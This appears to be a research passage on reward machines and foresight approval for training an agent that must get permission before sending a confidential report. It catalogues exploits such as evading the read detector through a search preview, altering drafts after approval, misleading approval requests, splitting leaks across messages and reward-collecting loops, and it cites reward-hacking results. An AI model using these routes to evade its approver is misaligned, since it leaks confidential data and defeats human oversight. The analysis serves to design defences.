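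Obligations are harder to enforce this way. Suppose the agent must enter every message it sends in a register within ten steps, with a penalty of −1 at the tenth step if the entry is missing. If making the entry takes one tool call, a one-step learner has a reason to make it only at the tenth step. If it takes two calls, one to open the register and one to write in it, opening the register at the ninth step earns nothing. If the register is still closed at the tenth step, every action earns −1, so the learner never has a reason to open it. The approver can fix this by scoring each action according to the penalty it expects to follow. At the ninth step, opening the register then scores 0 and every other action scores −0.9.

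The two readings of "until" from the section on temporal logic differ in the same way. Under the weak reading, "send nothing until someone approves" is only a prohibition, and one-step penalties are enough to enforce it. The strong reading adds an obligation to get approval eventually, and enforcing that requires a forecast.

An action can also lead to a dead end without breaking any rule. Suppose the reporting agent can close the approval ticket, after which nobody can grant permission. Based on immediate reward alone, closing the ticket in u₁ scores 0, the same as asking. If the machine has a memory state for "ticket closed", that state has value 0, so with forecasts included, closing still scores 0 but asking scores 0.9. A program can find such dead ends by checking which states have no path to *done*. It can't find dead ends that the machine doesn't record, such as an approver who never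 agrees after refusing once, so the approver's own forecast has to account for those.

Some rules look like prohibitions but take foresight to follow, because they limit what happens in the world, not what the agent does. Camacho and colleagues tested one such rule in a simulated wildfire on a 3 × 3 grid: no cell should burn for more than two turns in a row. The agent can put out only one cell at a time, so it has to act before a violation occurs. Each cell that met the rule for the whole episode added 100 to the reward. Doing nothing earned 263 on average. The planner with a three-step look-ahead earned 423 without shaping and 527 with it. Four stronger planners ran out of memory without shaping and earned between 617 and 637 with it.

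### Looking ahead to the next memory state

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), which plans only as far as the next change of memory state. HRM trains a separate small policy, called an option, for each transition in the machine. The task of delivering both coffee and mail has nine options, including four for staying in the same memory state. Each option for moving to a new memory state earns a bonus for reaching it, and a higher-level policy chooses which option to use next.

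The paper calls this approach myopic because an option makes its transition as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes afterwards. In the coffee task, the robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another one would make the whole trip shorter. In the grid worlds, HRM usually learned faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies.

Two tasks with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, show when this matters. In the first, the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. CRM completed about nine laps and HRM about six. CRM learned to slow down before each turn, while HRM ran to the point at full speed, overshot it and had to brake.

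In the second task, the robot had to run past five points and got a reward only at the last. Running at full speed to the next point is close to the best strategy for this task, and each option gets its bonus as soon as the robot reaches that option's point. HRM did best, reaching the end in fewer than 90 steps. CRM was unreliable and needed about 120 steps in its better runs.

An approver who considers only the memory state u makes the same mistake as HRM. Suppose the agent has a poor draft that is worth 0.3 when sent. One more step of editing would raise its value to 1, but permission covers only the draft the approver has seen. If the forecast depends on u alone, asking now scores 0.9 and editing scores 0.81, so the agent asks for permission to send the poor draft. If the forecast also depends on the draft, asking now scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and editing still scores 0.81. The machine's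 values are a useful starting point, but the approver also has to consider the environment state s.

### Longer horizons

Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode, which Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia. The agent optimises its rewards over the next M steps, and the approver's forecast stands in for everything after that. In their grid experiments, M = 1 is MONA and M equal to the episode length is ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, M-step myopia counts the next M rewards in full and gives later ones no direct weight.

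Those later rewards can still affect training indirectly when M is greater than 1. With a horizon of two steps, the first action gets credit for the reward at the second step. That reward depends on the second action, which training has shaped using the reward at the third step. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect effect to be hard to predict but probably less harmful than optimising the later rewards directly.

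With a longer horizon, it also matters how often the forecast counts. In the formula from Farquhar and colleagues, it counts once, at the end. Heath's objective instead sums the approval at every step within the horizon, which is equivalent for one step but not for two. Under Heath's objective, with action values as approval, sending in u₂ scores 1, while asking again and then sending scores 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, so an agent with a two-step horizon keeps putting off the send. Potential-based shaping avoids this if Φ = V, because all the potentials except the first and last cancel. Cheng and colleagues avoid it by giving the forecast less weight as the horizon grows.

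In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied both the horizon and the quality of the approval. As they added more random noise to the forecasts, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the hack. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon, but they avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval. A poor forecast can therefore be worse than none if the horizon is long enough for the agent to learn the task without one.

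The safe range of horizons depended on the length of the hack. In a version with four partly see-through boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned the hack. A designer usually doesn't know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate. Heath tried horizons of one and four steps in pilot runs with learned approval and saw no return to strong hacking, but agents rarely learned the task in those same short runs.

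A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with three steps and a single choice, in which a one-step agent earns 91 in total and a two-step agent earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. The first path has the higher total after one step (1 against −1), the lower total after two (−9 against 9), and the higher total again after three. Only an agent that optimises the full horizon is sure to get the highest total.

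With a horizon of two steps, the reporting agent can learn from payouts alone to ask permission, because the request then gets credit for the permitted send. With three steps, it also learns to read the file first. These longer horizons would make foresight approval unnecessary, but even two steps give the agent a reason to steer the memory. Suppose, as before, that the approver grants half of honest requests and nine in ten misleading ones. With a two-step horizon, an honest request is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and a misleading one 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With one step and no forecast, both are worth 0.

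In Camera Dropbox, the hack takes more steps than the intended behaviour, so a horizon can be long enough for the intended behaviour but too short for the hack. But a misleading request for permission takes exactly as many steps as an honest one, so any horizon long enough to teach the agent from payouts that permission is useful also rewards it for getting permission dishonestly. Foresight approval can teach the agent to ask without this side effect, as long as the approver scores the request before answering it.

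A designer might still use a longer horizon for parts of the task that don't involve the approver. For example, rewards could count over several steps of research and writing, but never across a request for permission. No known experiment has tested this, and the agent could still learn any multi-step hack that fits between two requests.

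## How a remembered approval can be exploited

A reward machine makes approval depend on a record of earlier events, so an agent can gain from mistakes in that record. Each part of the machine has its own typical failure.

| Part | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | It misses an event or reports one that never happened | A search preview shows the file, but no *read* event appears |
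| Memory states | Histories that deserve different rewards lead to the same state | The agent changes the draft after the approver agrees |
| Permission | It outlives the reason for it | New confidential figures enter the shared draft after the approval |
| Payouts | A cycle pays every time the agent goes round it | The agent rereads the file to collect another bonus for asking |
| Approver | The agent influences the answer to its request | The request plays down the confidential figures |

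Whether training turns such a mistake into a habit depends on which rewards count towards each action.

### A reading that the detector misses

Suppose the reporting agent can open the confidential file in two ways. The file reader always produces a *read* event. A search tool shows the same text in a preview, which the detector misses with probability q. Suppose also that a full report sent from u₀ now earns a reward of 1, because many reports use only public material and need no permission. The calculations for the reporting agent in this section are original and, unless stated otherwise, again assume γ = 0.9 and an approver who always agrees.

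The honest route through the file reader is worth 0.81. If the detector catches the preview, the machine moves to u₁ and the agent has to ask, so this route is worth 0.81 too. If the detector misses it, the agent has a full report while the machine is still in u₀. It can send the report at the next step, which is worth 0.9. On average, the preview is worth

0.9q + 0.81(1 − q) = 0.81 + 0.09q

A full-horizon learner therefore prefers the preview whenever q is above zero. The advantage is only 0.009 for q = 0.1, and noisy training might miss it, but it grows when the approver is likely to refuse. If half of all requests succeed, the two routes are worth 0.74 and 0.74 + 0.16q. If the approver never agrees, they are worth 0 and 0.9q, so the incentive to evade the detector is strongest for the reports that the approver would block. A larger penalty for a breach doesn't help, because an agent that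 sees the memory state already never sends from u₁.

With a one-step horizon, the result depends on how the approver forecasts.

| Basis of the reward for opening the file | File reader | Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Full-horizon return | 0.81 | 0.81 + 0.09q |
| One step, payouts only | 0 | 0 |
| One step, forecast from the detected memory state and the finished report | 0.81 | 0.81 + 0.09q |
| One step, forecast from the detected memory state alone | 0.81 | 0.81 − 0.081q |
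| One step, forecast by an approver who sees how the agent opened the file | 0.81 | 0.81 or less |

A one-step learner trained on payouts alone has no preference, since opening the file earns nothing either way. Scoring with a forecast based on the detected memory state and the finished report brings the hack back in a single step, because opening the preview then scores higher in itself. Leaving the report out of the forecast avoids this only because the forecast then values the missed case as if the agent still had to start work. An approver who sees the search log knows that the agent still needs permission, and so forecasts a request followed by a send, which gives 0.81. The approver can also score the preview lower for going around the file reader.

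The approver also has to correct the reward for sending the report. After a missed reading, the machine gives a reward of 1 for an unapproved report, whatever the horizon. MONA's formula adds the approver's score to the machine's reward, so the approver would have to give −2 to bring the total down to −1. This correction isn't needed if the approver's score is the whole reward, as in the training step described earlier.

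If the detector misses a reading or reports an approval that was never given, the agent can send without permission. The opposite errors only make it ask again. A designer can therefore set the detector to report *read* on slight evidence and *approve* only on strong evidence. Taking both events from places the agent can't bypass or write to is safer still. The storage system can log every access to the file, whichever tool made it, and the approver can press a button instead of sending a message that the agent could imitate. In Camera Dropbox, the agent could reach the detector and learned to block it.

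Even an accurate detector can produce many false reports of a rare event. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes a coffee-machine sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. Only 2 of the office's 108 cells contain a machine, so when the sensor reports one, there is only a 65% chance that it is there. If approvals are equally rare among an agent's steps, about a third of the approvals reported by an equally accurate detector never happened.

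### Beliefs over memory states

The simplest way to handle an uncertain event is to accept it if its probability is above 50% and move the machine accordingly. A wrong decision then stays in the memory until a later event happens to correct it. Another way, which Umili and colleagues also used, is to keep a belief, a probability for each memory state. After each step, the new probability of state u′ is

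b′(u′) = Σ b(u) × P(σ)

The sum covers every old memory state u and set of events σ that together move the machine to u′. P(σ) is the detector's probability for σ.

Suppose the machine is in u₁ and the approver writes "looks fine so far", which the detector rates as 80% likely to be an approval. A tracker that accepts likely events moves to u₂, where sending scores 1, although one in five such messages is not an approval. A tracker that keeps a belief over states gives u₂ probability 0.8 and u₁ probability 0.2. The expected score for sending is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while asking again scores 0.9 in either state, so the agent asks. It would send only if its belief in u₂ were above 0.95.

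The agent can still exploit the way the belief changes. If it reopens the same message, the detector may report 80% again. The formula counts this as new evidence and raises the belief in u₂ to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The score for sending is now 0.92, higher than the score for asking, although the chance that the approver agreed is still 80%. The coffee robot has the same problem. If it stays in one cell and its sensor fires three times, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96.

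The detector can easily avoid counting a message twice by giving each message an identifier. Double counting is harder to avoid when many slightly different observations depend on the same hidden fact.

### Experiments with unreliable events

In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of tracking the memory state. The first treats each likely event as having happened. The second updates a belief about the memory state at every step as if all detections were independent. The third predicts the memory state from the whole history, so it can learn that several detections have the same cause. In the three larger environments, the third tracker was a neural network trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with the correct memory states. The agents never saw the true events, but their rewards during training were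 correct.

In the gold-mining task, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. In the traffic-light task, an agent with only a forward-facing camera has to fetch a package, and it gets a penalty when it returns home if it crossed on red. In the kitchen task, the agent has to finish three chores, each of which has a 1/3 chance of being done already. It can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen.

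| Task | Accept likely events | Independent belief | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs once at a cell that holds pyrite, then leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several different places |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the crossing, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |

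Because the light is red less than half the time, the first tracker always recorded that no violation had happened when the agent reversed and couldn't see the light. The second tracker made the opposite error, as its belief that an event had happened rose without new evidence. If a cell has a 30% chance of holding gold, the tracker's belief that the agent has found gold after k digs there is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 51% after two, although digging again can't change what the cell contains. Its belief that all the chores were done rose in the same way while the agent was outside the kitchen, until the agent had no reason to go in.

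The third tracker did almost as well as an agent given the true events in all four environments, including one where a simulated robot car matches colours to their names. A recurrent network without the machine made little progress in any of them. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn from the available data. In office work, forbidden sends are likely to be among these transitions.

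Reversing through the crossing and opening the file through the preview are both routes that the agent's tracker records as harmless. But in the traffic-light task only the agent's memory was wrong, so a better belief solved the problem. When the detector also determines the reward, the reward itself is wrong, and a better belief only helps the agent predict it.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents Prob-IRM, which also learns the machine and works directly from noisy events, whereas Corazza and colleagues' method handles noisy rewards. Prob-IRM samples several possible event sequences from each episode and looks for a machine that balances simplicity against the sequences it fails to explain. The agent then acts on a belief over the machine's states.

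The researchers tested it on three office tasks, each on five sets of ten random maps, and on three tasks with moving balls, each with five random seeds. They set the confidence of the sensor for each task's first event to 100%, 90% or 80%.

| Method | Office tasks | Moving balls |
|---|---|---|
| Prob-IRM | Solved all three, except one set of maps on the hardest task at 80% | Solved all three |
| Learned machine that trusts each detection | Solved without noise, much worse with it | Worse with noise, and failed the longest task even without it |
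| Recurrent network without a machine | Failed at every noise level | Slow on two tasks, failed the longest |

Prob-IRM nearly matched an agent with a handwritten machine, though it needed more training. At 80% confidence, agents could learn to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five.

When the researchers made all the relevant sensors in the coffee task unreliable, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. With the handwritten machine, a small chance of wrongly recording success accumulated at every step, and the episode sometimes ended early as a result. The chance of a false permission could accumulate in the same way for an office agent. If a detector falsely reports an approval in 1% of steps and nothing cancels it, the chance of at least one false permission within 200 steps is 87%.

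With a fixed threshold of 0.7, the agent learned the coffee task, but at 0.9 the detector rejected every event and the agent learned nothing. Beliefs need no threshold, but Prob-IRM also calculates the training reward from them. The reward is the increase in the belief that the task has succeeded, minus the increase in the belief that it has failed. An agent could therefore earn reward by repeating an ambiguous detection. The researchers acknowledge that repeated detections inflate the belief, but report little practical effect in their experiments. The experiments assume that someone knows for certain how every episode ended. For the reporting agent, that would require discovering every leak.

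### Histories that the machine merges

A machine with a perfect detector can still treat different histories as the same. The reporting machine has no event for editing, so the agent can ask for permission with a harmless draft, add the confidential figures after the approver agrees, and send from u₂. The extra step reduces the value by 10% for a full-horizon learner, so the learner gains if the client values the new draft at more than 1.11 times the old one.

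The remedy is to tie the permission to a specific recipient and draft. When the approver agrees, a program stores the recipient and a fingerprint of the draft, a short code that changes if the text changes. If either one later differs, the detector emits an event that returns the machine to u₁. The machine still needs only three memory states, because the detector does the comparison.

To find other merged histories, a program can list pairs of short histories that lead to the same memory state and ask the approver whether the same next action deserves the same reward after both. This check would expose the difference between *read, approve* and *read, approve, edit*. The check works only if *edit* is on the list of events, so someone also has to look for facts that the detector doesn't report.

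A learned reward machine can fail to distinguish two histories if the training environment never produced one of them. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the robot can reach the office only after visiting the coffee machine, so the simplest machine that fits its experience rewards reaching the office and ignores the coffee. Similarly, if the mail program used in training refuses to send anything without approval, the learner may produce a machine that rewards every send. With a mail program that allows unapproved sends, that machine would reward leaks. The paper suggests adding histories that the candidate machine accepts but the environment cannot produce, though it is not obvious how long these should be.

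A learner that tolerates noise can also omit a rule. In another example from the paper, visiting either of two places completes the task. The learner's penalty is 6 points for adding the second place to the machine and 5 for ignoring the single episode that ended there, so it leaves the second place out. More such episodes would eventually change the result, but an agent that has learned to follow the current machine may rarely produce them. The rule that a second reading cancels permission could be lost in the same way. A designer who already knows this rule should write it into the machine and let the learner fill in the rest.

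### Permissions that outlive their reason

An approver agrees to an action under particular circumstances, which can change before the agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), language-model agents are prone to it because they plan each task afresh, mix tool calls with reasoning, and lack the usual ways of joining a check and an action into one indivisible operation.

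The delay can be long enough for the content to change. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes browser agents that capture a page, reason about it for several seconds or longer, and then apply the chosen action to the page, which may have changed by then. In the reporting agent's case, a colleague may add figures to a shared draft after the approver has read it. The agent has done nothing since the approval, so a machine that reads only the agent's actions stays in u₂.

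An agent can also exploit the delay on purpose. If the approver agrees more readily before the sensitive figures arrive, a full-horizon learner gains by asking early and keeping the permission. One-step training on payouts doesn't reward the early request, but an approver's forecast can if the approver gives the agent credit for securing permission while it is easy to get.

*Atomicity for Agents* proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before the action, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, *Mind the Gap* tested three defences together on 66 tasks: rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the relevant state had changed, and fusing separate tool calls into one. This reduced the share of executed trajectories with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

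Approval allows a stronger version of fused tools, in which the approver's button sends the exact text on the screen and the agent has no time to use the permission for anything else. If the agent must send the report itself, the permission should expire after a few steps and cover only one message. If the agent sends several messages per episode, the reward machine must therefore return from u₂ to u₁ after each one.

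### Loops that pay repeatedly

Suppose the designer adds a bonus each time the approver agrees in u₁, to teach the agent to ask. Rereading the file cancels the permission, so the agent can ask again and collect another bonus. A full-horizon learner prefers this cycle to sending the report once the bonus exceeds about 0.21 with γ = 0.9, or about 0.02 with γ = 0.99.

A one-step learner trained on the machine's rewards avoids this particular loop, because rereading in u₂ earns 0 and sending earns 1. It can still repeat a single action that scores well every time. The simplest fix is to give the bonus only for the first approval, which requires an extra memory state. A program can also add up the rewards around every cycle in the machine and report any cycle with a positive total.

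Language models have learned to exploit repetition in similar ways. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes models trained to reason, with a reward for each reasoning step. With two existing types of step reward, the measured reward rose quickly while the output became repetitive and accuracy fell. Tying each step's reward closely to the final outcome made training more robust, but this remedy would not suit MONA, where approval must not depend on outcomes.

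*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques and whose reward depended on how closely they resembled human ones. Late in training, it began to write identical critiques repeatedly. The reward for the critiques rose while the reward for the final judgement fell. The researchers then instructed the model comparing the critiques with human ones to check for repeated arguments first.

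*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that run commands. A program penalises the agent for running the same command a third time in a row, for commands that only wait, and for intermediate steps without any action. The program never gives rewards, so the agent can't earn reward by exploiting the check. A small reward machine could do this counting, so a record of the past can prevent loops as well as create them.

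### Influencing the approver

Under MONA's theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence its approver. A remembered permission makes this more serious, because one successful request can allow several later actions. With the short horizon, a request earns no reward for the permission that follows it. But if the same person or model both scores and grants requests, wording that earns a higher score may also make a request more likely to be granted. Training can then produce misleading requests even though the permission never counts as reward.

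The influence can be subtle. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning summarised two applications that were identical except for nationality. It described the English applicant's finances in more doubtful terms than the Welsh applicant's. A request for permission could likewise contain only true statements and still make a confidential table sound routine.

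Automated approvers can also fail in cruder ways. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a model that learned to append a second problem to its answer. The reward model scored the appended problem instead of the real task and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. An agent could similarly attach a harmless request to a dangerous one.

A designer can give the agent less room to persuade by replacing free text with a form that names the file, the recipient and the draft. The approver should read the draft itself, not the agent's description of it. Having different people or models handle scoring and permission also helps, because an argument that persuades one may not persuade the other. If the draft misleads both, these measures don't help, and the approver has to check the draft against the file.

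### What a stateless approver misses

An approver without memory is open to another kind of attack, in which the agent splits a forbidden act into acceptable steps. Suppose the approver rejects any message with more than ten confidential figures. The agent can still send thirty figures in three messages of ten, and the short horizon offers no protection because each message earns approval on its own. A machine that counts the figures already sent can stop the second message.

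*ScalePRM* found that models change the size of their steps to get more reward. When the average score per step made up 40% of the reward, they split simple operations into many trivial steps to raise the share marked correct. Under another scoring rule, they put the entire solution into one step and received full marks. A rule that counts what the agent discloses gives the same total however the agent divides its work into steps.

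An approver who rereads the whole transcript could also notice the three messages, but an explicit machine is easier to test. With three possible events, a program can run the reporting machine on every history of one to six events, of which there are at most 1,092. A program can't test a language model that judges transcripts this completely, because the model's answer may depend on the wording.

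The drawback is that the machine repeats its mistakes exactly. If the detector always misses a route, that route will keep working until someone corrects the detector, whereas a person reading the transcript might become suspicious. This is another reason to let the approver also read part of the log.

### Whether the agent should see the approval state

An agent that can't see the memory state may not know when it needs permission. In the earlier calculation, an agent with no memory of its own leaked the file in 2/9 of episodes. But showing the state also lets the agent see when the detector has made a mistake. In the preview example, if the display still reads u₀ after the agent has opened the file, the agent knows it can send.

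Li and colleagues prove that whenever the agent can observe the full state of the environment, seeing the true events as well doesn't change its best behaviour, because it could work them out itself. If part of the environment is hidden, seeing the events can change it. In their example, the environment is permanently in one of two hidden states, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each action that matches the state. Without the events the agent can only guess, but a single event reveals which action is right. The detector's random misses are hidden in the same way, and displaying the memory state reveals them.

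Suppose the agent remembers its own actions but can't see the machine's state. After opening the preview, it doesn't know whether the machine is in u₀ or u₁. Sending at once has an expected reward of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and asking first yields 0.9. The agent therefore skips the request only if q is above 0.95, whereas an agent that sees the state gains from the preview at any q above zero. With a penalty of −10 instead of −1, the threshold rises to 0.99, so hiding the state makes larger penalties effective.

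The protection is weaker if the approver never agrees, because asking is then worth nothing. The agent gains by sending without asking once q exceeds 0.5, or 0.91 with the larger penalty. Hiding the state also causes a problem in long tasks: if compaction removes the reading from the agent's context, the agent no longer knows that it has to ask.

A compromise is to show only whether a permission is in force. The display reads "no" in both u₀ and u₁ and "yes" in u₂. An honest agent that remembers opening the file can still follow the best policy, asking when the display shows "no" and sending when it shows "yes". After opening the preview, the agent sees "no" whether or not the detector registered the reading. If the agent asks and the display still shows "no" after the approver agrees, it can infer that the detector missed the reading, but by then it already has the agreement.

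There is no such reason to limit what the approver sees. An approver who sees the full memory state and the underlying log can notice a file access that never reached the reward machine.
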